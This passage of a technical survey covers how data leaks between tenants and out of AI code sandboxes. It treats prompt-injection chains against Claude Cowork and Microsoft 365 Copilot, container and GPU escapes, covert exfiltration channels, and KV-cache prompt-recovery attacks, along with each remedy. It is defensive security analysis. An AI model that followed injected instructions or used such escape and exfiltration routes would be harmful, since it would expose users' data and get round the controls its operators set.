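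As a safeguard against sending data out, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval when a custom GPT uses an official link to an outside service. No such request appeared in this case, because the model treated the container as unable to send data out. When asked directly, ChatGPT denied that the uploaded data had gone anywhere, so a model's own account is poor evidence of what its container has sent.

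Willison's January test shows how easily a path like this can go unnoticed. He tried to make ChatGPT's file-download tool leak information by putting the information in a web address, but the tool refused because the address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. He concluded that the feature was probably safe, though he wondered how it would hold up against an experienced security researcher. His test covered the download and web tools, but the DNS leak bypassed both. OpenAI finished fixing the leak on 20 February.

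Check Point Research also used the path to run commands inside the container. The results went straight to the researchers' server without appearing in the conversation, so the model's safety checks could not filter them. The researchers had access only to the attacked conversation's container, not to another account's.

This flaw let data out of the sandbox and onto the public internet, but it did not connect one account to another. Someone who built a malicious custom GPT could have received details from other people's conversations, which OpenAI does not normally let builders see, but the details would have travelled through an outside server. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem when Check Point reported the flaw. Check Point found no indication that anyone had exploited it, according to VPNCentral's *ChatGPT flaw allowed silent data exfiltration*. An Amazon code interpreter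 also left DNS open, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*.

The DNS fix could not have closed the channel that Check Point described in September, because a container could still have used the internal package repository even if it could not look up any outside names.

### Uploads through an approved address

In the Claude Cowork attack, the files left through an interface that Anthropic had built to receive files, unlike DNS and the package repository, which were not supposed to carry customers' files. Cowork's proxy controlled egress with an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and blocks all others. The list had to include Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork cannot work without it. But the same address also accepted file uploads from any Anthropic customer.

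The hidden instructions in the malicious file therefore had to supply only the attacker's API key, which Anthropic's servers use to identify the account making a request. Claude uploaded the user's files with that key, and the proxy checked only the upload's destination.

Anthropic's servers could not detect the theft, because a request from Cowork looked the same as one from any other program. The key identified the attacker's own customer account, so the servers stored the files there. Ordinary separation between accounts therefore did not protect the victim, even though the attacker never gained access to the victim's account or session.

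Anthropic had designed Cowork so that the user's credentials never entered the virtual machine, but the attacker got around this by supplying a key. Evidence of such an attack can also be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that when a malicious tool result steers a model into sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

Anthropic's fix is a proxy that accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks header fields that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic placed it inside the virtual machine because Cowork's requests can be identified only there. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy, whereas it would first have to escape the virtual machine to reach a proxy outside.

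Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function available there. For example, an administrator might allow a code-hosting site so that an assistant can download software. Unless another rule prevents it, the assistant can also upload files to the site, including to someone else's account.

A domain rule can also cover more sites than an administrator expects. The cloud company Vercel warns in the documentation for its code sandbox that the allowlist limits the hostname a program uses to set up a connection, but the server that answers may host several sites and pass the request to a different one.

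### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In October 2026, the security start-up AIR announced that data could leave Vercel Sandbox even when the code inside contacted only approved servers. The flaw involved digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity when they set up an encrypted connection. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how AIR's researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. The certificate caused that server to send a request containing the data to a server the researchers controlled. Vercel's filter did not block the transfer because the sandbox never contacted the researchers' server directly.

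The demonstration took data out of a sandbox and did not involve another customer's sandbox. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, partly because the flaw appeared to be longstanding. Vercel had not released a fix as of 13 October. According to AIR, the company had said it needed time and did not yet know what form a fix would take. The flaw matters only to customers who restrict outgoing traffic, since sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default, according to Vercel's documentation.

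### Closing the paths

The code did not break out of its container or virtual machine in any of these cases. Each time, it had permission to use a service for one purpose, and the service could also do something that the people who granted the permission had overlooked. Two months before AIR's announcement, Tuttle (2026) made a similar argument on Vercel's own blog, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*: "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." However, egress control at the edge of OpenAI's network would not have stopped the transfer between ChatGPT accounts, because the accounts exchanged the data through a service inside that network.

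The table shows how the main remedies would have affected the three leaks that the providers have closed.

| Remedy | ChatGPT package repository | ChatGPT name lookups | Claude Cowork uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate writable data for each tenant | Blocks the leak | No effect | No effect |
| Read-only credentials for the repository | Blocks the leak | No effect | No effect |
| DNS filter that permits only approved names | No effect | Blocks the leak | No effect |
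| Proxy that checks whose key a request carries | Helps only if the repository also separates tenants | No effect | Blocks the leak |

Separating writable data means that the service stores whatever a container writes under that container's tenant and shows it to no one else. The service has to take the tenant's identity from something that code in the container cannot change, because otherwise an attacker could claim to be another tenant. Tenants can still share packages, so the provider doesn't need thousands of copies of the same library.

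A provider can apply the same rules to DNS lookups as to connections. Vercel's firewall does this, and its strictest setting blocks all lookups. Configuration details also matter. Tuttle mentions systems that treat an empty allowlist as permission to connect anywhere, and others in which two components interpret the same hostname differently.

A proxy that checks identity needs reliable information about where a request came from. Vercel can forward a sandbox's requests to a proxy the customer controls, along with a token that identifies the team, project and sandbox. The proxy can then apply different rules to different sandboxes, or reject an operation even when the destination is acceptable. To read encrypted requests, Vercel briefly decrypts them on the way out, using a certificate authority (an issuer of certificates that a computer trusts) created for that sandbox alone. Cloudflare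 (2026) also creates a separate authority for each sandbox, so a program that obtained the private key from one sandbox could not use it to impersonate trusted websites to another.

Both companies can also keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox. At Vercel, the firewall adds the credential to an outgoing request only when the request matches the customer's rules, such as a particular destination and operation. Code in the sandbox can therefore use the credential's permissions without being able to see or copy it. But the Cowork case shows that files still need protection from an attacker who supplies a different key.

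The sandbox also doesn't need the same connections throughout its life. Tuttle suggests allowing package downloads during a trusted set-up stage and removing access to the repository before untrusted code runs. This works well for a program with a fixed list of libraries, but it is harder for a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which may need another library partway through a conversation.

Read-only credentials would have been the simplest fix for ChatGPT's repository, since the containers only needed to download from it. They would have removed the channel that Check Point found, but others might have remained. If the repository saves a copy of a package after the first download, a customer with read-only access can still affect how quickly the next customer receives it. A provider could close this slow timing channel by loading the permitted packages in advance, so that delivery times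 don't depend on what other customers have requested.

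## Shared kernels, hosts and graphics processors

Sandboxed code still shares a kernel, a physical machine and sometimes a graphics processor (GPU) with other tenants. Attackers could get around ChatGPT's sandbox through the package server and DNS lookups. A flaw in the layers beneath a sandbox can expose more, because those layers control every program on the machine.

A container runs on a host machine, where the Linux administrator account, root, can read every file and the memory of every running program. If one tenant's code escapes its container and becomes root on the host, it can read every other container's files, access keys and unfinished work. It can also use the host's network connections, which are often less restricted than the container's. Becoming root inside a container is much less serious, because the kernel normally still confines that root user to the container.

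An attacker on the host may also find data from earlier customers. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined software for running language models on consumer computers. In one test, the prompts of 11 of 12 previous tenants were still recoverable. Text from the prompt remained in the host's ordinary memory even when a GPU did part of the model's work. The large providers use different software, so less data may remain on their servers.

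### Four ways to separate tenants

The table compares four arrangements. The costs are typical ones, and they vary with the program.

| Arrangement | What neighbours still share | What must fail before code reaches a neighbour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary containers | The kernel, its cached files and the hardware | The kernel, or privileged software that manages the containers | Almost full speed; starts in well under a second |
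| gVisor | The real kernel, behind gVisor's own, and the hardware | gVisor, and then the real kernel or the limits on what gVisor may ask of it | Slower for programs that use many files or connections; starts almost as fast as a container |
| MicroVMs | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor, or the hardware's own separation | Close to full speed; starts in a fraction of a second, but each needs memory for its own kernel |
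| Dedicated hosts | The provider's network and internal services | One of those services | Full speed; the customer pays for idle time, and a new machine can take minutes to start |

gVisor barely slows a program that draws a chart, because the program spends most of its time on arithmetic. It slows the installation of a library with thousands of small files more, because it has to handle several requests to the kernel for each file.

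Providers can also run containers inside a virtual machine reserved for one tenant, so that an escape from a container leads only to that tenant's virtual machine. Even a dedicated host would not have closed the covert channel through ChatGPT's package repository.

### Copy Fail and the shared page cache

In spring 2026, a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) showed how much containers on one host share. The flaw dated from 2017 and affected most Linux distributions. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found it using AI-assisted analysis, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026).

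Reading a file from disk is slow, so the kernel keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache. Any program that opens the file later reads this copy. A bug in the kernel's encryption code made the kernel use part of the page cache as scratch space. An ordinary program could use the bug to change four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file it could read, even one it had no permission to alter. By repeating this, it could rewrite a whole section of another program.

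Each container appears to have its own files, which ought to limit the damage. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, explains why it doesn't:

1. Developers build the contents of a container in layers, such as a basic Linux system, then Python, then their own application.
2. When two containers on one host use the same layer, the host can store that layer once for both.
3. If a container edits a file from the layer in the normal way, the kernel first makes a private copy for that container.
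4. Copy Fail bypasses this step and changes the cached original.
5. Any other container that reads the file from the same layer receives the altered version, and runs it if it is program code.

Im demonstrated this with a compromised container and a payments service built separately on the same Python layer. The service had no flaw of its own, but when it started, it loaded a Python file that the attacker had altered in the cache. The file on disk never changed, so a disk scan would have found nothing wrong.

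On many shared systems, an ordinary customer can start containers, so an attacker does not need to break into one first. Im describes how a customer could choose the same base layer as the victim and ask to run on the same host. A code interpreter could make the attack easier, because if a provider starts every session from the same image, two sessions on one host have nearly all their program files in common. Im's demonstrations did not involve an AI assistant, however.

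The flaw also allowed an escape to the host. Some systems save memory by giving containers read-only access to the host's copy of runc, the program that starts containers. Code in a container could alter runc in the page cache, and the host would run the altered version as root the next time it used the program. Im gained root this way on a server in Amazon's managed service for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. An advisory republished by Miggo describes a similar route on Talos Linux, a system built for Kubernetes, where anyone allowed to create a container could take over the host.

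In *copy.fail*, the blogger obormot compares the page cache with a KV cache that several tenants share. Each is a single store that serves everyone, with no separate area for each tenant.

Providers had little time to respond. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) gives the timeline. The finder reported the flaw privately to the kernel's developers on 23 March, and they added a fix to the main version of Linux on 1 April. Red Hat, which sells its own version, learned of the flaw on 22 April and rated it moderate. A week later the finder published a working exploit, and Red Hat sped up its fixes, releasing the first on 4 May. In the five days between the exploit and that first fix, Red Hat's customers could only limit access or switch off the vulnerable function. By 1 May, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned of a working exploit "in the wild"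 and of the risk to cloud systems.

According to Im, gVisor and microVMs both stop the Copy Fail attack, because a container inside them does not use the host's page cache directly. A seccomp rule that denies access to the kernel's encryption interface also blocks it. Claude's web version runs code in gVisor, so by this analysis one Claude session could not have used Copy Fail against another.

### What OpenShift's extra controls stopped

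Red Hat (2026) tested the same flaw, with more reassuring results. Sean Rickerd, a technical marketing manager at the company, ran the exploit on OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes product. He became root inside a container within seconds. He then tried several common ways of reaching the host, and all failed.

OpenShift had mapped the container's root user to an account with few powers outside the container. It also used SELinux, a Linux feature that restricts programs even when they run as root. Rickerd cautioned that the result might have been different if an administrator had started the container with looser settings.

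Rickerd and Im tested different escape routes, so their results do not contradict each other. Rickerd tried to leave the container using its root user's powers, whereas Im altered a cached file and waited for another container or the host to run it. Rickerd did not report trying Im's method. The published exploit becomes root by altering the cached copy of a system program, so Rickerd's success with it suggests that the cache could be changed on OpenShift too. A neighbouring container that used the same copy might have run the altered program. OpenShift's controls limited what the attacker could do as root, but they did not give each container its own page cache.

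In a later test, Red Hat tried a related kernel flaw called Fragnesia. Rickerd loosened the controls in stages until the container had almost every privilege OpenShift could give it, and SELinux still blocked the last step, which involved obtaining extra powers inside a new user namespace (a separate set of user accounts). Copy Fail does not need those powers, so the result is weak evidence of whether SELinux would protect neighbours from it.

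Both posts promote Red Hat's products, but the second reports four related Linux flaws in about 14 days, all of which allowed tampering with cached files. This weakens the case for relying on patches, because a provider that had fixed Copy Fail would still have been exposed to the other three. Giving each tenant a separate kernel would have kept any damage to the page cache within one tenant.

### ChatMate, from a document to the host and back

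Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and it can read a user's email, files, calendar and chats. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack on it by Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik. The attack combined a prompt injection with an escape from the sandbox:

1. The victim uploads a Word document that contains hidden instructions and asks Copilot to fill in some details.
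2. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and runs the attacker's code in its code interpreter.
3. The code becomes root inside the sandbox by changing a start-up script that ordinary users should not have been able to edit.
4. It then contacts a service on the host that helps to fetch container images. The service does not check who is asking or where on the host a request will make it write a file. The attacker uses this to run code as root on the host.
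5. The sandbox has no internet access, but the host does, so the code on the host connects to the attacker's computer.
6. The attacker sends a prompt back along the same path. It reaches Copilot as the output of a program, and the hidden instructions have told Copilot to follow that output and return the answer.

The attacker could then read the answer and keep sending prompts until the conversation reached its maximum number of turns. Rubrik calls this "remote prompt execution".

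Lahav at first thought the escape would expose only files that passed through the sandbox, such as an uploaded spreadsheet. Most of a user's Microsoft 365 data never goes there. The return path to Copilot made the attack much more serious because Copilot could search the victim's mail and files and send back what it found.

From the host, Lahav looked for other tenants' containers and found none he could reach. He wrote that "we were alone on the node" (a node is a host in a Kubernetes system). He had also been unable to contact other Copilot sessions from inside the sandbox, whether under the same account or different ones. ChatMate broke out of the sandbox and exposed the victim's own data to an outsider, but it did not cross from one tenant to another.

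The host was a virtual machine, and Microsoft had apparently put no other tenant on it. If several tenants had shared it, root access would probably have exposed all their containers. Lahav's check doesn't establish whether Microsoft limits every host in its cloud to one tenant.

The sandbox ran on Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions, a service that anyone can rent from Microsoft, so Lahav could study an identical sandbox in his own account without Copilot's safety checks. Microsoft fixed the flaws before he recorded the final demonstration, so he simulated the connection to the attacker's computer, but he says the rest was real.

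### When Microsoft fixed the flaw

Published accounts differ on when Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-32193, the flaw that allowed access to the host. Lahav reported it on 10 February 2026 and says Microsoft fixed it in mid-April, after fixing the root flaw inside the sandbox on 19 March. Callahan, writing for forkast.news, dates the patch to June.

The June date comes from Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), published on 9 June. The advisory gives the same date for the fix but lists the fixed version as v0.20260213.5. Microsoft uses dates in the version numbers of its host images, and *CVE-2026-32193* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists this version as 2026-02-13.5. The number therefore suggests a build from 13 February, three days after Lahav's report.

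Microsoft most likely prepared the fix from a February build, had it in place for Copilot by mid-April and announced it in June. The version number alone does not show when customers could install that build. The advisory covers only Azure Kubernetes Service, whose customers had to update their hosts themselves, so some may have remained exposed after Microsoft protected Copilot.

Microsoft rated the host flaw critical and scored it 8.8 out of 10. That score does not cover the whole ChatMate chain. The advisory lists no known exploitation.

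### The harmless root flaw of 2025

Microsoft had treated an earlier root flaw in Copilot's sandbox as minor. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes a script that ran as root and called a helper program without giving its full path. The system first looked for the helper in a folder that ordinary sandbox code could change, so Bernard put a substitute there and it ran as root.

Bernard, who works for the security company Eye Security, said this had gained him "Absolutely nothing!" The root user's folder was empty, the logs held nothing of interest, and Microsoft had patched every known way out of the container. The flaw did not expose another session, account or tenant. Bernard reported it on 18 April 2025. On 25 July Microsoft told him it had fixed the flaw and closed the case with a rating of moderate, which was too low for a reward.

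The rating matched what Bernard had shown. But Lahav found another way to become root in Copilot's sandbox and used it to watch the network traffic there. He learned from the traffic which Azure product the sandbox ran on, so he could study the host service that he later exploited. Microsoft paid $48,000 for that discovery. Root access inside a container can help an attacker find the next flaw even if it is harmless in itself.

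Human researchers are not the only ones to have broken through such barriers, since AI agents also crossed isolation boundaries in 2026.

### Data left in GPU memory

The GPUs that run language models have their own memory, and isolating containers doesn't by itself clear one program's data from that memory before the next program starts. Chat users can't normally run their own programs on the provider's GPUs, so the risk is greater at companies that rent out shared GPUs or run models that customers upload.

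Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs. Any program that could use the GPU could read what the previous one had left there, even if the two ran in different containers or belonged to different users.

Trail of Bits, a security company, used this to reconstruct another user's conversation with a language model. Its program first collected enough fragments of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to identify which openly available model was running. Each time the model produced a word, the program then captured the input to the model's last layer, about 4 kilobytes. An attacker could download the same model, run its last layer on the stolen input and obtain the word.

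On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a program ran on the GPU, which added up to 181 megabytes for one query to a model with 7 billion parameters. The reconstructed text had occasional missing, repeated or wrong words but was easy to follow. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers replaced one of the victim software's calculation routines with a more typical version.

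The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA, whose GPUs run many of the large AI services, said its products were not affected. Earlier research had found similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs, which may be why the company had already dealt with the problem. Some of the affected vendors had released fixes by January 2024, but AMD was still working on one. Developers can also protect themselves by making each GPU program clear its local memory before it finishes, though they often can't see or change the GPU code in the libraries they use.

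### The NVIDIA toolkit and AI hosting services

In 2025, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs, had a flaw that let a customer run code as root on the host. The toolkit runs a helper program as root on the host whenever a container that uses the GPU starts. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the helper accepted settings from the container's own image, so a customer who supplied the image could include a setting that made the helper load the customer's code.

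Wiz, a cloud security company, proved this by having the code write a file on a test host. The code escaped the container but did not touch another customer's data. On a host shared by several customers, the same flaw would have exposed all of them. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw.

The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Many of those environments would not have let strangers supply containers, which means another tenant could have attacked far fewer of them.

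In 2024, Wiz researchers had already found weaknesses at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, which run customers' models. Starting as ordinary customers running their own code, they got far enough into each service's shared infrastructure to put other customers' data at risk. All three companies fixed the flaws. In its 2025 post, Wiz adds that container escapes like the one in NVIDIA's toolkit had also given it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

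Wiz concludes that a service with many tenants needs at least one barrier stronger than containers, such as virtual machines. Im gives the same advice after Copy Fail.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Some newer attacks change a GPU's memory without permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold someone else's data.

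*GPUBreach* (2026) uses flipped bits to change a GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. A program that controls its own page table can read and write all of the GPU's memory. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, the researchers could read secret encryption keys and cut a language model's accuracy from 80% to zero. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they also gained root access to the host by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

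CyberInsider reports that the University of Toronto team disclosed the attack to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a reward, and NVIDIA said it might update its advice on Rowhammer.

Error-correcting memory, a common defence, detects and repairs some flipped bits. *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack on GPUs that have this protection, and its scenarios include an attacker and a victim taking turns on the same cloud GPU. Both attacks target GDDR6, memory common in workstation cards and some cloud servers. The largest AI servers mostly use a different type, so the results don't show that the GPUs behind ChatGPT or Claude are vulnerable.

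### Inferring a neighbour's work from timing

Other attacks use the GPU's normal behaviour as a side channel. *SparLeak* (2026) examines models that save time by using only selected parts of the earlier text. The selection depends on the text and affects how the models use memory. The researchers used these memory patterns on a shared GPU to infer attributes of a user's query and recover words from the answer.

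NVIDIA's GPUs can also be divided into hardware partitions meant to keep tenants apart. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) tested these partitions on the GH200, a chip that combines a processor and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each region of main memory, and a driver moves the busiest regions closer to the GPU. The partitions share the counters and the driver, so activity in one partition can prevent or delay a move in another.

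The researchers could usually tell from the delays which language model a neighbour was running. They also estimated the length of the neighbour's prompt to within about five tokens (words or parts of words) on average, but did not recover the prompt itself. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits per second, enough to send a 40-character access key in about 0.04 seconds.

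NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue. It called the leaked information coarse and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. The researchers reply that the attack does not require a shared NVLink. Calling the information coarse is reasonable for the prompt lengths and model names, but it doesn't address the covert channel, which could carry any data that a program in the victim's partition could read.

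One tenant can sometimes detect another's activity even when each has a whole GPU. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied two GPUs in one server that reached main memory through the same controller. When a model on one GPU sent a lot of data to main memory, reads from the other GPU became slower. The attacker timed only its own reads and needed no access to the victim's data or assistant.

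Longer answers kept the memory busy for longer. From the timing, Song and colleagues ranked answers by length almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). They could also tell whether a model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, but only for models whose refusals were much shorter than their other answers. Detecting a refusal could reveal that a neighbour had asked for something forbidden, but not what it was.

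The attack failed on about a third of new victim processes, usually because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. The attack also needed a steady flow of data to main memory, which occurs when a model is too large for its GPU. A production system built with the serving programs vLLM and LMCache moved its data in short bursts and leaked too little to be useful to the attacker.

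Song and colleagues found two defences that left the attacker doing no better than guessing. A provider can place tenants on GPUs whose memory traffic goes through different controllers, or it can make the victim's pattern of memory use look the same whatever the model is doing.

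## Caches and batches shared between users' prompts

Most of the timing attacks on GPUs revealed traits of another tenant's work, such as the length of a prompt. When tenants share a KV cache, an attacker with only an ordinary account can confirm the wording of someone else's prompt by guessing how it begins and timing the reply. The server replies faster when it has already processed the same opening for another user.

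### How the cache matches two prompts

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes every token of the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each token it processes, the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the keys and values take up roughly one megabyte per token, so a server soon runs short of memory if it stores the same text twice.

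A token's keys and values depend on that token and everything before it. Two prompts that begin with the same words therefore have identical keys and values up to the first difference. A server that has kept them from the first prompt can skip that part of prefill for the second. The second answer starts sooner, but the rest arrives at the usual speed.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the difference on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token of the answer took 149.6 milliseconds when the server processed everything and 32.8 milliseconds when it reused stored results. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds, so a shorter match leaves a smaller gap. The effect also appeared on an Apple computer running entirely different software.

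The serving program vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each block a label. It computes the label with a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and different inputs practically never do. The rule is:

h_0 = H(tokens of block 0)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j)

Each label after the first includes the label before it, so a block matches only if all the earlier blocks match too. Suppose two 48-token prompts have the same first 40 tokens. Blocks 0 and 1 match, which saves the work for 32 tokens. Block 2 differs, so the server recomputes all 16 of its tokens, including the eight that are the same.

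The rule doesn't take the tenant's identity into account, so if a hospital sends a prompt and a stranger later sends the same text, both prompts produce the same labels and the server finds the hospital's blocks. This reveals to the stranger that somebody else sent the text recently, but it doesn't reveal any text the stranger hadn't already typed.

### Testing guesses about another tenant's prompt

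To test a guess, an attacker sends it to the server, asks for a single-token answer and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that the opening was already in the cache. The attacker can rarely repeat the measurement, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and the second reply will be fast whether or not the guess was right.

Suppose a company's application builds prompts from a template the attacker knows, and each prompt includes a customer's four-digit code. The code is split into two tokens, each from 00 to 99. Some servers match prompts against the cache token by token, so the attacker can try up to 100 values for the first token, keep the one that gives a longer match, and then try up to 100 for the second. This takes at most 200 guesses. If the server matches only whole blocks of tokens, a guess with only the first half right looks the same as one that is completely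 wrong, so the attacker may have to try all 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations.

The example assumes that the attacker knows every token before the code and any that follow it in the same block, and that the prompt fills that block. It also assumes that both halves of the code are in one block. If a block ended between them, the attacker could guess each half separately and would again need at most 200 guesses. Every guess must reach the server that holds the victim's blocks before the server deletes them, and the attacker must read every result correctly. Even then, the attacker learns a code that someone used, but not whose it was unless the template also includes a name.

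Addagada shows that a prompt is much easier to guess when the attacker knows its template. A block of 16 unknown tokens has about 10^83 possible contents for a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, so guessing free text block by block is infeasible. An eight-digit account number in a known template has only 10^8 possible values. An attacker who already has an account number and only wants to know whether someone has asked about it needs a single guess. Larger blocks make unknown text harder to recover but don't protect against this kind of check.

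Some services use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough in meaning. An attacker can probe it with questions that only roughly match what other users asked.

### Recovering whole prompts on a test server

Wu and colleagues presented the attack PromptPeek at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. PromptPeek reads the order in which answers come back and doesn't need to measure how long they take. SGLang, another open-source serving program, normally moves the requests with the longest cached match to the front of its queue, and the attack uses this to recover a prompt one token at a time:

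1. The attacker's own language model suggests likely next tokens for the part of the prompt recovered so far.
2. The attacker sends a group of identical filler requests, then the candidates, then more filler. The filler consists of the recovered part plus a token that is almost certainly wrong.
3. The server processes the first filler requests and caches them, so the remaining filler now has a longer match than any wrong candidate. The wrong candidates drop to the back of the queue.
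4. A correct candidate matches the victim's prompt for just as many tokens as the filler matches itself. It keeps its place, and its answer arrives before the second group of filler.

The researchers tested PromptPeek on SGLang running Llama2-13B, an open model, on one A100 GPU. They reported average success rates of 99% for recovering the user's input when the attacker knew the template, 98% for recovering the template when the attacker knew the input, and 95% when the attacker had no prior knowledge. All three figures count partial recovery as success. In the hardest case, PromptPeek recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts completely and 236 partly, and failed on 22.

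The number of requests an attacker needed varied greatly from word to word. An attacker with no background knowledge needed 4,093 candidate requests to recover the first part of the word "Frankish" in a history question, while one with some background knowledge needed 24. In another case, an attacker who knew a template for calculating body mass index needed only 60 requests to recover the user's sex, age, weight and height.

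These counts exclude the filler requests and come from tests with only one simulated user sending prompts. In a separate test with more users, the attack recovered shorter pieces once there were more than about 200 users, because their requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory. The researchers did not test a public cloud service, where a guess may go to a different GPU from the victim's prompt. PromptPeek recovered text from another user's prompts on a test server, but it did not expose any real customer's data.

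### The audit of commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 companies that sell access to language models to find out which ones cached prompts and how widely they shared the cached results. The tests ran in September and early October 2024.

The researchers used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer would have sent. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt up to 25 times. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers measured how long the first token took to arrive. They used a statistical test to compare 250 of these times with 250 for completely new prompts. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

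The researchers tested each company in stages, first with one user in both roles, then with two users in the same organisation where the service allowed it, and finally with unrelated accounts. A test cost less than nine dollars. Eight companies cached prompts. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared at least one model's cache among all customers. Anthropic, the eighth, shared its cache only within an organisation, as its documentation stated.

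The audit found that an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, shared its cache between unrelated customers. GPT-4o mini, the chat model tested, shared its cache only within an organisation. *Prompt Caching 101* (Jaiswal, 2024), written for OpenAI's developers, described the same limit, but a customer who read it could not have known that the embedding model behaved differently.

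The audit showed that a stranger could detect a matching prompt, but Gu and colleagues could not turn this into a practical way of recovering unknown text. They could not reliably tell whether one more token was in the cache, and a single wrong token ruins every later guess. The signal also faded as prompts became shorter than about 1,000 tokens. PromptPeek had an advantage because the server it attacked reordered its queue in a way that revealed even a one-token difference.

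Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the audit was published.

### How providers limit sharing today

The large providers now restrict cache sharing by customer, though they define a customer differently. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, Microsoft by Azure subscription, and Google Cloud, for Claude, by project. According to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), commercial services generally limit a cache to an organisation, workspace or account, and Fireworks, one of the seven companies that had shared caches across all customers, gives timing attacks as the reason.

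This prevents the attack between unrelated customers but leaves it possible within an account. An employee could test guesses about prompts that the finance department sends through the same organisation. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company worried about this could create separate organisations for different groups of staff.

Resellers that serve all their clients through one account leave a bigger security gap. Sun and Xiao observed some of them merging their clients' identities, which lets those clients share a cache. Companies that run vLLM themselves also have to set it up to separate their users' caches, because by default vLLM matches cached prompts on text alone.

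### What heavy load does to the signal

Most published attacks were demonstrated on quiet servers. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the timing signal on a vLLM server while real people were using it, and added artificial requests to make it busier.

The main measure was effect size, the gap between the average cached and uncached times divided by how much the times normally vary. It was 0.78 with only the real users' traffic and fell to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests continuously. The tests detected no further change with four or eight programs. The server still saved the same work, but random queueing delays hid most of the saving. A similar drop occurred on a vLLM system that spread one model over two GPUs, while results for SGLang were inconclusive.

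Another experiment paired each cached request with an uncached one and counted how often the cached one was faster. "Busy" here means the share of each test during which extra requests were running.

| Extra requests | Cached request faster | Majority of nine pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| Busy about 61% of the time | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Busy almost all the time | 58.4% | 69.9% |

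Oddly, the signal was weakest at medium load. Abu Bakar suggests that a server with bursts of traffic may change state between the two requests in a pair, while a constantly busy one is more consistent. The last column is calculated as if the nine pairs were independent, but a real attacker would struggle to get nine independent readings of one guess because the first reading puts the guess in the cache.

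Load doesn't count as a defence, because the provider doesn't control it and an attacker can wait for a quiet hour. Abu Bakar also points out that creating artificial load would slow the service for everyone. The result is useful in testing, because a measurement from a quiet server overstates the risk at busy times, while one taken on a busy afternoon understates the risk at night. The result applies only to attackers who time their own guesses.

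### Separate caches and partial sharing

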